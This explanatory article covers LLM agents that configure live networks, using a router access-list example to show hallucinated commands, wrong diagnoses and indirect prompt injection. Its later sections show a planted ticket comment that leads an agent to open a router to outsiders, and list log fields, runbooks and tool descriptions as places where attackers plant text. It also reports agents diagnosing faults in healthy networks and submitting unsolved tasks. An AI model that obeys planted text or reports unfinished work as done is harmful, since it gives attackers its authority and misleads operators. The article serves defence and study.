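# Hallucination and Prompt Injection in Language-Model Agents That Operate Live Networks, and the Runtime Defences

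## How a language-model agent operates a network

A language-model agent for network operations is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of software behind chatbots, chooses and calls tools over several steps to complete a task on a computer network, such as finding out why a branch office's connection has slowed down, answering an alert, or changing a firewall rule. The agent works from tickets, alerts, logs, chat messages, runbooks (written procedures for engineers), and telemetry (measurements and events that devices report about themselves). Some agents only advise, but others hold credentials for devices that carry live traffic. An agent with these credentials can issue a wrong command because of a false statement, which may come from the model itself or from an attacker who put it where the agent would read it.

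### Routers, access lists and a small example

Networks carry data in packets. Each packet has a source address, a destination address and usually a port number, which identifies the service it is meant for, such as 443 for encrypted web pages or 22 for remote login. Routers connect networks and forward each packet towards its destination. To work out where to send packets, they use routing protocols such as RIP, OSPF and BGP to exchange information about the addresses they can reach. A bad setting on one router can therefore redirect traffic on other routers whose settings have not changed.

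An access list is a numbered list of rules that permit or deny traffic. The router compares each packet with the rules from the top down and applies the first one that matches. If no rule matches, it drops the packet. Access lists, addresses, routing settings and user accounts make up the router's configuration, the text that determines how it handles traffic.

Take a router, R1, at the edge of a company's network. It applies an access list named EDGE-IN to incoming traffic. In the notation of Cisco's router software the list looks like this:

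```
ip access-list extended EDGE-IN
 10 permit tcp any host 10.20.0.10 eq 443
 20 permit tcp 192.0.2.0 0.0.0.255 host 10.20.0.11 eq 22
```

Line 10 lets anyone reach the web server, 10.20.0.10, on port 443. Line 20 lets the 256 addresses of the block 192.0.2.0/24 reach 10.20.0.11 on port 22, and 10.20.0.11 is the host through which the administrators manage R1. R1 drops everything else by default. Now a ticket arrives asking the network team to stop one address, 203.0.113.7, from reaching the web server. The right edit is one line:

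```
 5 deny ip host 203.0.113.7 host 10.20.0.10
```

The rule's position number matters as much as its wording. If the same rule were at position 30, R1 would report no error, but 203.0.113.7 could still load the site because line 10 would already have let its packets through. A correct edit must also let everyone else reach the web server and let the administrators log in through 10.20.0.11, though the ticket mentions neither requirement.

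### Ways to change a configuration

The command line is the oldest way to operate a network. *An Experimental Study on the Functional Correctness of Network Device Configurations* (2026) describes it as a manual process in which an engineer enters vendor-specific commands or loads a configuration file, either at the device or over a remote connection that someone first had to set up locally. Because the commands vary by vendor and the replies are text for humans to read, the command line suits a language model better than it suits most other software.

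NETCONF, a management protocol, replaces typed commands with structured data. A companion language, YANG, describes which settings a device has and what values each may take, so software can reject a malformed change before it reaches the device. (RESTCONF does a similar job over web requests.) For EDGE-IN, this check would catch port 70000, which is not a valid port number, but not the deny line at position 30, which is well-formed. More generally, *A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop* (Cui, Xing and Zhang, 2026), a working draft for discussion among internet researchers, warns that a recommendation with valid syntax can still rest on stale telemetry, misread local policy or ignore a maintenance window. It also warns that NETCONF data typically arrives without descriptions of its fields, which makes a general-purpose model more likely to misread it.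 It recommends attaching the relevant YANG descriptions before the data reaches the model.

A third way is to go through a controller, a central program such as OpenDaylight that manages many devices at once. The agent calls the controller's interface, and the controller configures the routers. This is convenient, but it also means one call can affect many devices.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format in which an application offers tools to a model, each with a name, a description and a list of arguments. An MCP tool still operates the network through a command-line session, a NETCONF connection or a controller, so knowing that an agent uses MCP reveals little about what it can do. A tool that forwards any command to R1 gives the agent control of the whole router, whereas a tool that accepts only a list name, a position and a rule gives it much less. *Large Language Models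 for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey by Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), recommends narrow tools like the second and advises against broad shell access (a general command prompt) as the default.

### One pass through the agent loop

An agent uses the result of each step as input for the next. For the EDGE-IN ticket, it first reads the request, then queries R1 for its configuration and perhaps searches the logs for 203.0.113.7. In this easy case, it hypothesizes that line 10 lets the address in. It then proposes a command that adds the deny line at position 5. In the simplest design, the agent's next tool call executes that command on R1, while more careful designs have separate software decide whether the command may run. Finally, the agent checks R1 again to see whether the change had the intended effect.

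*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) implements this loop on emulated networks that run real vendors' router software. Its agents have five actions: fetch a configuration, apply commands, run a diagnostic such as a ping, wait for the network to settle, and submit the finished work. After each batch of commands, the agent sees the device's reply to every one, so it can try again if a command is rejected. However, an accepted command can still be wrong. In one task, the agent has to set particular routes to particular destinations by writing access lists, connecting them to adjustments in the RIP routing protocol, and choosing the right router, interface and direction for each adjustment. A mistake in any of these can leave traffic on the wrong path without any router reporting an error.

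The loop also has a compact mathematical description. Liu and colleagues record a run as a sequence (o₀, r₀, a₀, o₁, r₁, a₁, …), where o is what the agent observes at a step, r the reasoning it writes down and a the action it takes. Bilal and colleagues add the quantity missing from that record, the true state of the network, x:

xₜ₊₁ ~ P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, aₜ),  oₜ ~ O(oₜ | xₜ)

The next state depends on the present state and the agent's action, and each observation depends imperfectly on the state. The agent never has access to the state x, only to the observations o, which consist of configuration text, log lines and whatever someone typed into a ticket. If an observation is incomplete or false, an action that seems sensible can be wrong for the actual network.

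Liu and colleagues tested how well agents manage the loop when no one is attacking them, running 480 task instances under each of eight model settings, with at most 20 turns per task. The share of tasks solved in full ranged from 4.6% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, to 85.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both with extended reasoning off. In those two settings, the device or its environment rejected 45.5% and 2.0% of configuration and diagnostic actions, respectively. The DeepSeek agents spent more than half of their actions on checking, whereas Qwen3-8B put much more of its effort into issuing changes. The tests did not look systematically for side effects, so agents may have caused damage outside the task in some of the runs that passed. Liu and colleagues tested only Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 models, so their figures may not apply to others.

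### Tools by privilege

The damage an agent can do depends on its tools. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on network agents, gives its test agents six mock tools in four privilege classes. The right-hand column applies these classes to R1.

| Class | Tools of Shayoni and colleagues | For the EDGE-IN ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk read | Get telemetry, fetch logs, search the runbook | Count the recent connections from 203.0.113.7 |
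| Sensitive read | Query the topology | List the hosts behind R1 |
| Low-risk write | Open an incident ticket | Ask an engineer to confirm the address |
| High-impact write | Apply a configuration change | Add line 5 to EDGE-IN |

A sensitive read changes nothing, but its output is useful to an intruder. R1's configuration probably counts as sensitive, since it reveals the management host's address and the block of addresses that may log in to R1. The agent needs to see EDGE-IN to know where to put the deny line, so even this simple ticket requires a sensitive read followed by a high-impact write, a tool call that changes the behaviour of the live network.

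These classes are limited because they describe tools rather than edits. The same call can add line 5 or delete the whole of EDGE-IN, and both count as a "high-impact write". Bilal and colleagues instead divide tools into those that read, those that propose and those that execute. The tools that propose produce drafts, such as a written-out change to EDGE-IN that has no effect until something applies it.

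### Hallucination and indirect prompt injection

A hallucination here is model output that includes a command or device that does not exist, or states a network condition or cause that is false. The agent might write a command that R1's software does not support. It might report that EDGE-IN already blocks 203.0.113.7 without having checked, or attribute the web server's problem to a routing fault that never happened. No one causes these errors deliberately or chooses where they occur.

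In an indirect prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in material the agent will read while working, so that the agent follows them as if its operator had given them. The attack is indirect because the attacker puts text in a ticket, a log line or a chat message instead of addressing the model. Suppose the ticket about 203.0.113.7 ends by claiming that the security team has approved opening port 22 on 10.20.0.11 to everyone. If the agent complies, the management host is exposed to the whole internet. The attacker needs no account on R1, because the agent uses its own. Shayoni and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, who can write or influence operational text but cannot alter the approval records, the list of tools or the software that checks a call.

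Hallucination happens without an adversary, whereas prompt injection lets an adversary act with the agent's authority. An operator can estimate from past runs how often an agent invents things on ordinary tickets, and can plan around that rate. The estimate doesn't predict attacks, because an attacker chooses the time and target and can keep rewording the text until it works. The router also rejects some invented commands as invalid, but a planted request to open port 22 is likely to produce a valid rule.

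An outdated runbook can lead an agent to make a false statement about today's network, even though the model invented nothing and nobody attacked it. The output is still a hallucination by the definition above, but the document caused it. Bilal and colleagues therefore grade the material an agent reads. They treat signed configuration baselines and policies kept as code as authoritative, and runbooks and tickets as advisory. They treat chat logs, outside documents and log text that users can influence as untrusted. An agent may use untrusted material to form a hypothesis, but must not change the network based on it without an independent check. Shayoni and colleagues are stricter and treat tickets as untrusted. Their grading seems right where customers or other outsiders can write in the ticket system.

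### Deployment in late 2026

Few agents in published research have write access. Bilal and colleagues searched the literature up to 28 August 2026 and found 13 LLM systems evaluated on real operational workflows, in networks or in IT operations more broadly. One was a read-only assistant and seven were analysts that query tools and diagnose faults. Six of these eight had some connection to production. The other five could propose changes or execute them within limits, and four of these had been evaluated only in controlled settings such as testbeds and sandboxes. None of the 13 evaluations covered the whole process of proposing a change, verifying it independently, executing it and rolling back to an earlier working configuration. The survey could not include systems that companies run without publishing, so 13 is a minimum, though it fairly represents what outsiders can check.

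Optical networks, the fibre backbones of telecommunications, show a similar pattern. *Toward Agentic Optical Networks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes their use of LLM agents as early and exploratory. It also cites field trials in which agents running on local open-source models set up services and recovered from failures within minutes. These agents had write access outside the laboratory, though a trial is some way from routine operation.

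Much of the rest of the literature is advice on what operators should allow agents to do. Cui and colleagues have a person review each generated configuration before it reaches the network. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (2026) holds that operators cannot accept an LLM as an unconstrained control agent, and that drafting a change must remain separate from the authority to commit it. Liu and colleagues think few operators would let an agent configure a production network directly.

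Cisco, which sells network equipment and AI tools for running it, commissioned the research firm Omdia to survey 1,000 people responsible for IT and network operations, and published the results on 23 September 2026. About half said they already run agents that carry out operations in production, according to ITmedia's *ネットワーク運用、AIにどこまで任せる？*, a Japanese trade report. These operations include rerouting traffic, adjusting wireless settings and isolating suspicious devices. A Russian account, Открытые системы's *ИИ-агенты помогают управлять все более сложными сетями* (2026), reports that 51% use AI tools for corrective decisions in real time. Infobae's *El 84% de las empresas esperan gestionar sus redes con agentes* (2026) reports that 84% expect AI-led operation within a year and that nearly a quarter are comfortable with no human oversight.

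Workload is a plausible motive for these answers. According to the same survey, an average organisation receives about 4,100 monitoring alerts and events a day and closes about 46% of its network alerts without investigating them, and 57% of respondents say their change process cannot keep up. These figures also come from a company with something to sell, and the answers are self-reports that nobody has checked against actual systems.

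Computer Weekly's *How AI is being used to manage networks* reports a February 2026 survey of the telecommunications industry by Nvidia, which supplies the chips for much of this software. In the survey, 88% of organisations placed themselves at levels 1 to 3 on an industry scale of network autonomy whose top level is 5. Only about a quarter of the roughly 1,000 responses came from network operators. The article also repeats product claims that need careful reading. For instance, a Tata Communications platform reroutes traffic within seconds and without human help, but it uses deterministic multipath routing, which requires no language model.

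Similarly loose terms may explain why half of Cisco's respondents report agents working in production while researchers find hardly any to examine. "AI tools for corrective decisions" could include conventional machine learning as well as LLM agents. An agent that retunes an office's wireless channels counts as executing operations in production, just as an agent with permission to rewrite EDGE-IN would.

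## How invented facts and commands become configuration changes

Even without an attacker, an agent can damage a network by writing a command based on something false, which the router then carries out. Lira, Caicedo and Da Fonseca (2025), in *Network Self-Configuration based on Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, list three forms of this error in generated configurations: commands that stray from the goal, syntax that the device does not support, and references to network entities that do not exist. Unsupported syntax is much easier to notice than a command that strays from the goal, because R1 checks each command against its software's grammar but has no record of what the ticket asked for.

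### Commands that the router rejects

Operators often buy equipment from several vendors, each with its own configuration language, as Ben Houidi and Rossi describe in *Neural language models for network configuration* (2022). A model that has learned from manuals for all of them can mix them up. Asked to block 203.0.113.7, an agent might write this line, which belongs to the language of Juniper's routers:

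```
set firewall family inet filter EDGE-IN term BLOCK from source-address 203.0.113.7/32
```

R1 runs Cisco's software, so it returns an invalid-input error and leaves EDGE-IN unchanged. It returns the same error for a command that doesn't exist in any vendor's language. These hallucinations are the safest because the agent learns of the mistake immediately and the network doesn't change.

Liu and colleagues print a full run of the RIP task from the first section, in which the agent recovers from two errors. The agent first used the wrong configuration mode for the command that attaches an access list to RIP. The router rejected the command, and the agent reissued it in the right mode on the next turn. Later the agent tried a form of the command that the router's software did not support, and corrected it after the router rejected it. The finished configuration passed every test.

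However, a router rejects only the faulty line. In the same run, the router had already accepted an access list from the same batch, so the change was half applied. That did no harm there, but it could on R1. If an agent deletes line 10 of EDGE-IN to rewrite it and the replacement contains a syntax error, the web server has no permit line left and R1 drops every customer's packets.

Models have also become fairly good at syntax. NetConfEval, a 2024 test suite, measures how well models turn written requirements into configurations and other formal representations. According to *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026), GPT-4-Turbo scored close to 100% on the suite's simple translations and did worse on complex requirements. NetConfEval mostly graded static answers, so it could not measure what happens when an agent acts on a network and sees the result.

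In the interactive tests of Liu and colleagues, the rejection rate predicted success poorly. Turning on extended reasoning for Qwen3-32B raised the share of actions rejected from 9.0% to 13.9%, but also raised the share of tasks solved from 23.3% to 42.1%. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the rejection rate hardly changed, while the share of tasks solved fell by about 11 points to 73.8%. Part of that fall came from runs in which the agent broke the rule of one action per turn, received an error message and submitted the task without configuring anything.

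### Names and addresses that do not exist

Suppose the agent writes EDGE_IN, with an underscore, instead of EDGE-IN. Cisco's software creates an access list when a command names one that does not exist, and the routers in Liu and colleagues' run created several lists this way. R1 would put the deny line into a new list called EDGE_IN, which no interface uses. The agent would see no error and could find its line in the configuration, but 203.0.113.7 could still load the site.

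The reverse mistake is a setting that refers to a list that doesn't exist, such as one that filters an interface's traffic with EDGE_IN before anyone has written EDGE_IN. Depending on the vendor and software version, a router might refuse the setting, let all traffic through, or drop all of it. If it lets traffic through, the mistake can stay hidden until someone adds the first line to the list, when the default denial starts dropping any traffic that line doesn't permit. An operator should test how each kind of device handles a missing list before giving an agent write access.

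In *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026) classify a reference to something undefined as a semantic error, meaning that the file parses but its parts are inconsistent. They also classify it as a semantic error when the two ends of a link have addresses in different subnets. Software can find both problems by cross-checking the files, without knowing the purpose of the change.

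Cross-checking fails when the invented values are consistent with each other. In one of Liu and colleagues' runs, the task specified link addresses beginning with 192.168, but the agent replaced them with its own scheme, in which addresses began with 10. The new scheme was internally consistent but failed the tests, which checked for the addresses given in the task.

### Valid commands with the wrong effect

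The most dangerous commands are well formed and name only things that exist, but do something other than what the ticket asked. Error A and Error B are two examples that could arise from the EDGE-IN ticket.

In Error A, the agent adds the right rule without a position number. Cisco's software then places it at the end of the list:

```
 10 permit tcp any host 10.20.0.10 eq 443
 20 permit tcp 192.0.2.0 0.0.0.255 host 10.20.0.11 eq 22
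 30 deny ip host 203.0.113.7 host 10.20.0.10
```

Line 10 still lets 203.0.113.7 load the site, as in the earlier example of a misplaced rule. Line 30 can match only packets for other ports and services on the web server, which R1 would have dropped anyway. The agent can miss this error if it checks only that EDGE-IN contains the deny rule. If 203.0.113.7 tries other ports, R1's counter for line 30 also goes up, which looks like proof that the block works. The agent has to test whether a packet from 203.0.113.7 to port 443 gets through.

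In Error B, the agent writes a new list for the ticket and attaches it to the interface:

```
ip access-list extended BLOCK-WEB
 10 deny ip host 203.0.113.7 host 10.20.0.10
interface GigabitEthernet0/0
 ip access-group BLOCK-WEB in
```

R1 applies only one such list to an interface's incoming traffic, so BLOCK-WEB replaces EDGE-IN. The new list blocks 203.0.113.7 as requested, but it contains no permit line, so the default denial drops every other incoming packet too. Customers can no longer reach the web server, and the administrators can no longer log in to 10.20.0.11, the host they would normally use to undo the change. Someone who tests only whether 203.0.113.7 can reach the site will conclude that the ticket is done.

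Error A leaves the network unchanged, and the team wrongly believes it has solved the problem. Error B causes an outage. R1 accepts both without reporting an error.

This kind of replacement happened in the run printed in Liu and colleagues' paper. The agent attached one list to RIP updates leaving an interface, and on the next turn attached another to the same interface in the same direction. The router accepted the second command and silently discarded the first. The agent noticed only because it then checked the routes and saw that one had not moved.

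Another of their agents failed to summarise several RIP routes into one because it used a workaround familiar from BGP and OSPF instead of RIP's own command. The summary route never appeared, and the extra settings disturbed parts of the RIP configuration that the task required.

### False beliefs about the state of the network

An agent can also be wrong about the network before it writes a command. In tests by Liu and colleagues, some agents put several actions into one turn and then reasoned from replies they had never received. An agent working on R1 could likewise assume it had already read EDGE-IN, or that a block someone removed last week is still there.

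Tickets can also give an agent false beliefs. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 troubleshooting scenarios for eight emulated networks. In 80, the ticket accurately describes a real fault. In 24 it blames the wrong device, and in another 24 it gives the wrong cause. In the remaining 72, the ticket reports a fault in a healthy network. In one of these, users complain that their gateway drops out for a few seconds at random, although the researchers measured no packet loss.

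Three agents worked on these tickets with diagnostic tools, and a language model graded their written diagnoses. Tickets that blamed the wrong device or cause hardly affected accuracy, which moved by +2.5 and −2.1 percentage points from its level on accurate tickets. The agents had much more trouble with healthy networks. One agent, SADE, diagnosed a fault in 24% of them, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did so in 11%. The agents tended to keep probing until they found some harmless condition that could pass for a cause. In the TypoNet benchmark, unaided agents also reported faults on healthy networks.

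Tseng and colleagues then rewrote the 72 false tickets in five styles without changing the networks. Wording alone changed accuracy by up to 14.5 points. The agents handled a confident but mistaken ticket about as well as an accurate one, and a vague ticket much worse. Accuracy depended mainly on how much of the ticket an agent could check. An agent can test a named gateway with an address in seconds, but a complaint that "the internet keeps cutting out" gives it nothing definite to rule out. Requiring a device name and an address on the ticket form might therefore be an easy way to prevent some false diagnoses.

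### Wrong diagnoses and harmful repairs

A false diagnosis does its damage through the repair that follows. Suppose customers report that the web server is slow, and the agent sees in R1's logs that EDGE-IN is dropping thousands of packets. That is normal for a router facing the internet. The agent decides that the drops are the cause and adds one line:

```
 30 permit ip any any
```

The line is valid and stops the drops, as the agent intended. But the server is still slow, and anyone on the internet can now reach the management host.

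*A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) measures how often agents get the diagnosis right. Its benchmark, NIKA, contains 640 incidents built from 54 kinds of problem and runs them on emulated networks with more than 30 diagnostic tools. Wang and colleagues tested three models on 150 of the incidents, running each model twice with randomly chosen faulty devices.

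| Model | Detects a problem | Locates it | Identifies the root cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.0% | 36.0% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 | 89.0% | 68.7% | 55.3% |

Only 0.7% of GPT-5's tool calls produced an error, yet it missed the root cause almost half the time. When symptoms were indirect, it often stopped at a vague explanation such as an unstable link, even though the telemetry held more specific evidence such as corrupted packets and overflowing queues. Localisation and root-cause analysis got worse as the average network grew from 11 to 101 nodes, while detection stayed roughly constant.

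The 89% detection score should be read with caution because, as Tseng and colleagues point out, every NIKA incident contains a real fault. An agent that always reported a problem, without checking, would score 100%. NIKA also tests diagnosis but not repair.

ITBench (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) covers IT operations more broadly. Bilal and colleagues report that it had 94 scenarios and that early agents succeeded in 13.8% of those on site reliability (keeping services running) and 25.2% of those on security and compliance. Models have improved considerably since, so these figures are mainly useful as a baseline.

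Protogeros and colleagues tested repairs directly. Their benchmark, Cornetto, has 231 broken configurations for networks of 20 to 754 nodes, averaging about 16,000 lines each. The faults change less than half a percent of those lines on average. Each model receives the configurations, a map of the network and a list of the requirements that are currently failing, such as "router A can reach this block of addresses", and it must propose edits. Software then works out how the edited network would forward traffic and counts three quantities: the failing requirements that now hold (F), those that still fail (U), and requirements that held before but that the repair broke (R). From these come two scores:

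fix score = F / (F + U + R)

regression rate = R / (F + U + R)

The EDGE-IN errors can be scored against three requirements: 203.0.113.7 must not reach the web server, customers must be able to reach it, and administrators must be able to reach the management host. Only the first fails at the start. Error A fixes nothing and breaks nothing, so its fix score and regression rate are both 0. Error B fixes one requirement and breaks two, so its fix score is 1/3 and its regression rate is 2/3. The correct edit has a fix score of 1 and a regression rate of 0. All requirements count equally, so an edit with a low regression rate can still cut administrators off from the management host.

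GPT-5.2 had the highest average fix score of the nine models, 57.8%, and an average regression rate of 8.6%. It repaired 25.5% of the scenarios completely and without breaking anything. Claude 4.5 Opus had a lower fix score, 44.2%, but it completely repaired almost as many scenarios, 24.3%, and its regression rate was only 3.5%. An operator whose network is mostly working might reasonably prefer the Claude model, since its failed attempts did less new damage.

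These models had no tools to explore the network or test their edits. Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) followed up on the same 231 scenarios in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, letting four smaller models look up files and edit in steps. On average, this improved the restoration of correct behaviour by 12% and reduced regressions by 17%. Both studies used models that now have successors, so the 25.5% result applies to one generation of models working without tools.

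The size of real networks still limits newer models. *RoutingBench* (2026) tests six models, including GPT-5.4, as agents that analyse configuration changes in data-centre networks. It defines an agent's limit as the network size at which a quarter of the tasks either overflow the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) or run longer than an hour. Production networks typically change about once an hour, so a slower analysis would be out of date. GPT-5.4, which has a context window of a million tokens (word fragments), reached its limit at 50,000 routers.

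### How errors accumulate over a run

A repair takes many steps, and small error rates add up. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that 20 steps all succeed is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

So about one run in three contains at least one error. If each step is correct 99% of the time, a 20-step run has an 82% chance of being error-free, and at 95% the chance is 36%. Twenty steps is a realistic length, as the run printed by Liu and colleagues took 19 turns.

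Steps in a real run are not independent. An agent that misreads EDGE-IN at the start will probably choose the wrong position, write the wrong command and then check the wrong thing. When errors cluster like this, they fall in fewer runs, so more runs are clean. With 98% accuracy per step, the share of clean 20-step runs could be anywhere from 60%, if no run had more than one error, to 98%, if all the steps in a run succeeded or failed together.

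A run can also succeed despite errors. The 19-turn run included rejected commands and a list that silently replaced another, but the agent repaired all of it. An agent can only repair an error it detects, though, and its own checks are a weak safeguard when they rely on the assumption that caused the error. After Error A, an agent that assumes position doesn't matter will find the deny line at position 30 and close the ticket. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro submitted tasks it had not solved in 3.3% of runs with extended reasoning off, and Qwen3-8B did so in 46.0% with it on.

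### Requests with more than one correct reading

Some harmful changes involve no false statement at all. Suppose R1 now has the correct deny rule at line 5, and a new ticket asks the team to let a partner company, which uses the block 203.0.113.0/24, reach the web server on port 8443. The agent writes a correct rule:

```
 permit tcp 203.0.113.0 0.0.0.255 host 10.20.0.10 eq 8443
```

The blocked address, 203.0.113.7, is in the partner's address range. The new rule lets it reach port 8443 if placed at position 3, but not at position 7, because line 5 blocks the address first. R1 treats every other packet the same way in both cases. Both versions would pass a sensible set of tests: another partner address can reach port 8443, customers can load the site, 203.0.113.7 cannot load the site, and the administrators can log in. It is unclear from the ticket which version its author wants.

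Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation*, argue that better models will not solve this problem, because only the requester has the missing information. The group's 2023 study, COSYNTH, used automatic checks to catch faulty model output. The 2025 paper deals with output that is correct but can go in more than one place in the configuration.

They describe an access list as a sequence of rules S₁, …, Sₙ and write M(r) for the rule that handles packet r, the first one that matches it. After someone inserts a new rule S*, either its old rule or S* handles each packet. Two positions for S* are equivalent unless some packet matches both S* and a rule between them. In the example, a packet from 203.0.113.7 to port 8443 matches both S* and line 5, which lies between the two positions.

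The prototype Clarify asks the user questions to determine where a new rule belongs in an existing list. A language model first writes the rule separately from the existing ones, along with a short specification of what it should do. The user checks the specification, and analysis software checks the rule against it. A separate component, which uses no language model, then looks for an input whose outcome depends on which of two candidate positions the rule takes. It shows the user this input with both outcomes and asks which one is right. To limit the number of questions, the method collects the existing rules that overlap with the new one, asks about the middle one and discards half of the remaining candidates after each answer. If the new rule overlaps with 100 others, seven questions are enough.

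Overlaps are common in real networks. Mondal and colleagues examined 237 access lists from a large cloud provider and found conflicting overlaps in 69, of which 48 had more than 20 each. On a university campus, 37.7% of 11,088 access lists had conflicts. That figure falls to about 18.6% without the simple cases in which one rule's traffic lies entirely within another's, such as a specific permit followed by a general denial.

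In a small test, Clarify built the routing policies for three routers from scratch. GPT-4 wrote every rule correctly on the first attempt, but the user still had to answer 17 questions about where the rules belonged. The prototype handles only routing policies, which follow the same first-match logic as access lists. It can place a new rule only at the top or bottom, and Mondal and colleagues call it a toy demonstration.

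Operators who adopt agents to save time may not welcome more questions. An agent could instead follow a fixed policy, such as always ranking an existing block above a new permission. This would often be right, and safer than letting the model guess, but it would lock out the partner if 203.0.113.7 turned out to be the address its staff use. Asking only when two positions lead to different behaviour limits the number of questions, and the requester can answer "should 203.0.113.7 reach port 8443?" without knowing about access lists.

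### Grounding in documents and knowledge graphs

The usual remedy for hallucination is grounding, which means giving the model verified material so that it relies less on memory. Cisco's *Engineering trust* describes a troubleshooting system whose agents consult a local knowledge base of command syntax for different software versions, device configurations, network maps and vendor documents. The agents also share a knowledge graph, a database of devices, links, protocols, faults and their relationships, so that a name refers to the same thing for every agent. They must cite a source for each statement, such as a log or the output of a command. The post illustrates the need for grounding with a hypothetical model that guesses a command correctly 70% of the time and invents one the other 30%, but it gives no measured error rates for the system.

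For EDGE-IN, grounding would prevent several of the errors above. The knowledge base would give the agent Cisco's syntax instead of Juniper's. The graph would contain no list called EDGE_IN, and it could record that 10.20.0.11 is the management host.

Lira and colleagues instead train the knowledge into the model, by fine-tuning small models on examples drawn from vendor documentation. The resulting system was more accurate than their previous one and took one to five minutes per request, down from five to seven and a half. They call fine-tuning the only empirically validated way to reduce hallucination in specialised work such as this. That seems too strong, because retrieval has also produced measurable gains, though not for every model.

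Protogeros and colleagues had two models choose which configuration files to read before attempting a repair. GPT-5 mini identified 82.6% of the faulty routers, and its fix score rose by 5.7 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash identified only 68.1%, and its fix score fell by 4.7 points. Asadli and colleagues had models fetch files one step at a time, which lowered GPT-5 mini's fix score to 40.8%, from 49.1% when it received everything at the start. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B improved with step-by-step fetching. Its fix score rose from 14.8% to 20.0%, and its regression rate fell from 8.3% to 2.9%. Asadli and colleagues think GPT-5 mini handles long inputs well enough that fetching files only takes steps away from editing and checking.

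Retrieval can also be too selective. When Protogeros and colleagues gave models only the faulty files, an advantage no operator would have, the models nearly always did worse than with the whole configuration. This may be because a router's settings often look wrong only when compared with its neighbours'.

Errors A and B could occur even with perfect retrieval. Every command in them is correct Cisco syntax that a manual would supply. The agent could retrieve EDGE-IN and still fail to work out that line 10 matches first, or that a new list replaces the old one. No document records whether the partner's 203.0.113.7 should reach port 8443. The knowledge base can also be out of date. A link to a log line proves only that the line exists, since whoever caused the entry may have chosen its wording.

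## How planted text and false measurements reach the agent

An attacker who plants text where the agent will read it can change EDGE-IN through the agent's account on R1. Security engineers call this a confused-deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority (the deputy) misuses it on behalf of someone who has none. Bilal and colleagues point out that an attacker doesn't need to compromise a tool if they can get an authorised agent to misuse it.

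R1's own access controls do not block the command, because they check that it comes from an account with permission to edit access lists, and the agent's account has that permission. The command does not show whether the idea for it came from the network team or from a stranger.

Planted text can affect an agent because the model receives its standing instructions, the operator's request and the contents of the ticket together as text, and current models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted material, according to Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*. They cite a benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which a GPT-4 agent followed planted instructions about a quarter of the time, and more often when the attacker reinforced the wording.

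### An extra line in EDGE-IN

Suppose partner companies can comment on the ticket about 203.0.113.7. One commenter writes that the security team has approved full access for a contractor at 198.51.100.0/24, and asks the network team to include it in the same change. No such approval exists. An agent that believes the comment would leave EDGE-IN like this:

```
ip access-list extended EDGE-IN
 5 deny ip host 203.0.113.7 host 10.20.0.10
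 10 permit tcp any host 10.20.0.10 eq 443
 15 permit ip 198.51.100.0 0.0.0.255 any
 20 permit tcp 192.0.2.0 0.0.0.255 host 10.20.0.11 eq 22
```

Line 15 lets 256 outside addresses reach every host behind R1, including the management host, on every port. The line's position in EDGE-IN doesn't matter, since no other rule there blocks those addresses.

The change also does what the ticket asked. The address 203.0.113.7 can no longer reach the web server, customers can reach it, and the administrators can still log in. Scored against those three requirements, as in the Cornetto example, the change has a fix score of 1 and a regression rate of 0. A test would catch line 15 only if someone had written a requirement that strangers must not reach the management host.

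### Where an attacker can write

The ticket is one of several places where outsiders' text can reach the agent.

| Entry point | Who can write there | Example for R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket comments | Employees and, in many systems, customers and partners | The false approval for 198.51.100.0/24 |
| Chat | Staff, bots that post alerts, anyone with a stolen staff account | A message claiming an emergency |
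| Runbooks | Engineers and contractors with editing rights, vendors whose text they copy | A "known fix" for slow pages that opens EDGE-IN |
| Log fields | Anyone who can send the service a request | A sentence in the address of a page that doesn't exist |
| Device names and descriptions | Whoever configures the device, including owners of visiting equipment | The name a laptop gives when it joins the network |
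| Tool descriptions | The tool's developer, and anyone who can alter its updates | Extra directions in the description of a ping tool |

An attacker usually needs an insider's account to plant text in chat or runbooks, though staff also paste in text from outside. Planting text in logs requires the least access. *LogJack* (2026), a benchmark of attacks through cloud logs, assumes an attacker with no special privileges, because error messages typically include the input that caused the error. A web server's log, for example, often records the page a visitor asked for, the page they came from and the name of their browser. The visitor's software supplies all three and can put any text in them.

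In security work, the attack itself produces the evidence the agent will read. An intruder who probes a server knows that the defender's tools will collect the traces. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) contrasts this with attacks through documents or web pages, where the attacker has to place text in something a user will later retrieve.

Attackers can also plant text through cloud storage, where they choose file names that the provider records word for word. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) studies agents that investigate break-ins to decoys, which are fake resources set up to attract intruders. If a decoy accepts uploads, an attacker can use them to pass text to the investigating agent. Manivannan and Alharthi recommend separating the fields that the provider derives from those the client supplies. Their prototype groups events using only provider-derived fields, but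 it doesn't yet isolate client-supplied text before sending it to the model.

The kind of log also affects whether an attacker can plant text in it. R1's record of a dropped packet contains addresses, port numbers and a count, none of which can hold a sentence. The log of the web server behind R1 has many fields that can, and an agent investigating a slow website will probably read both logs.

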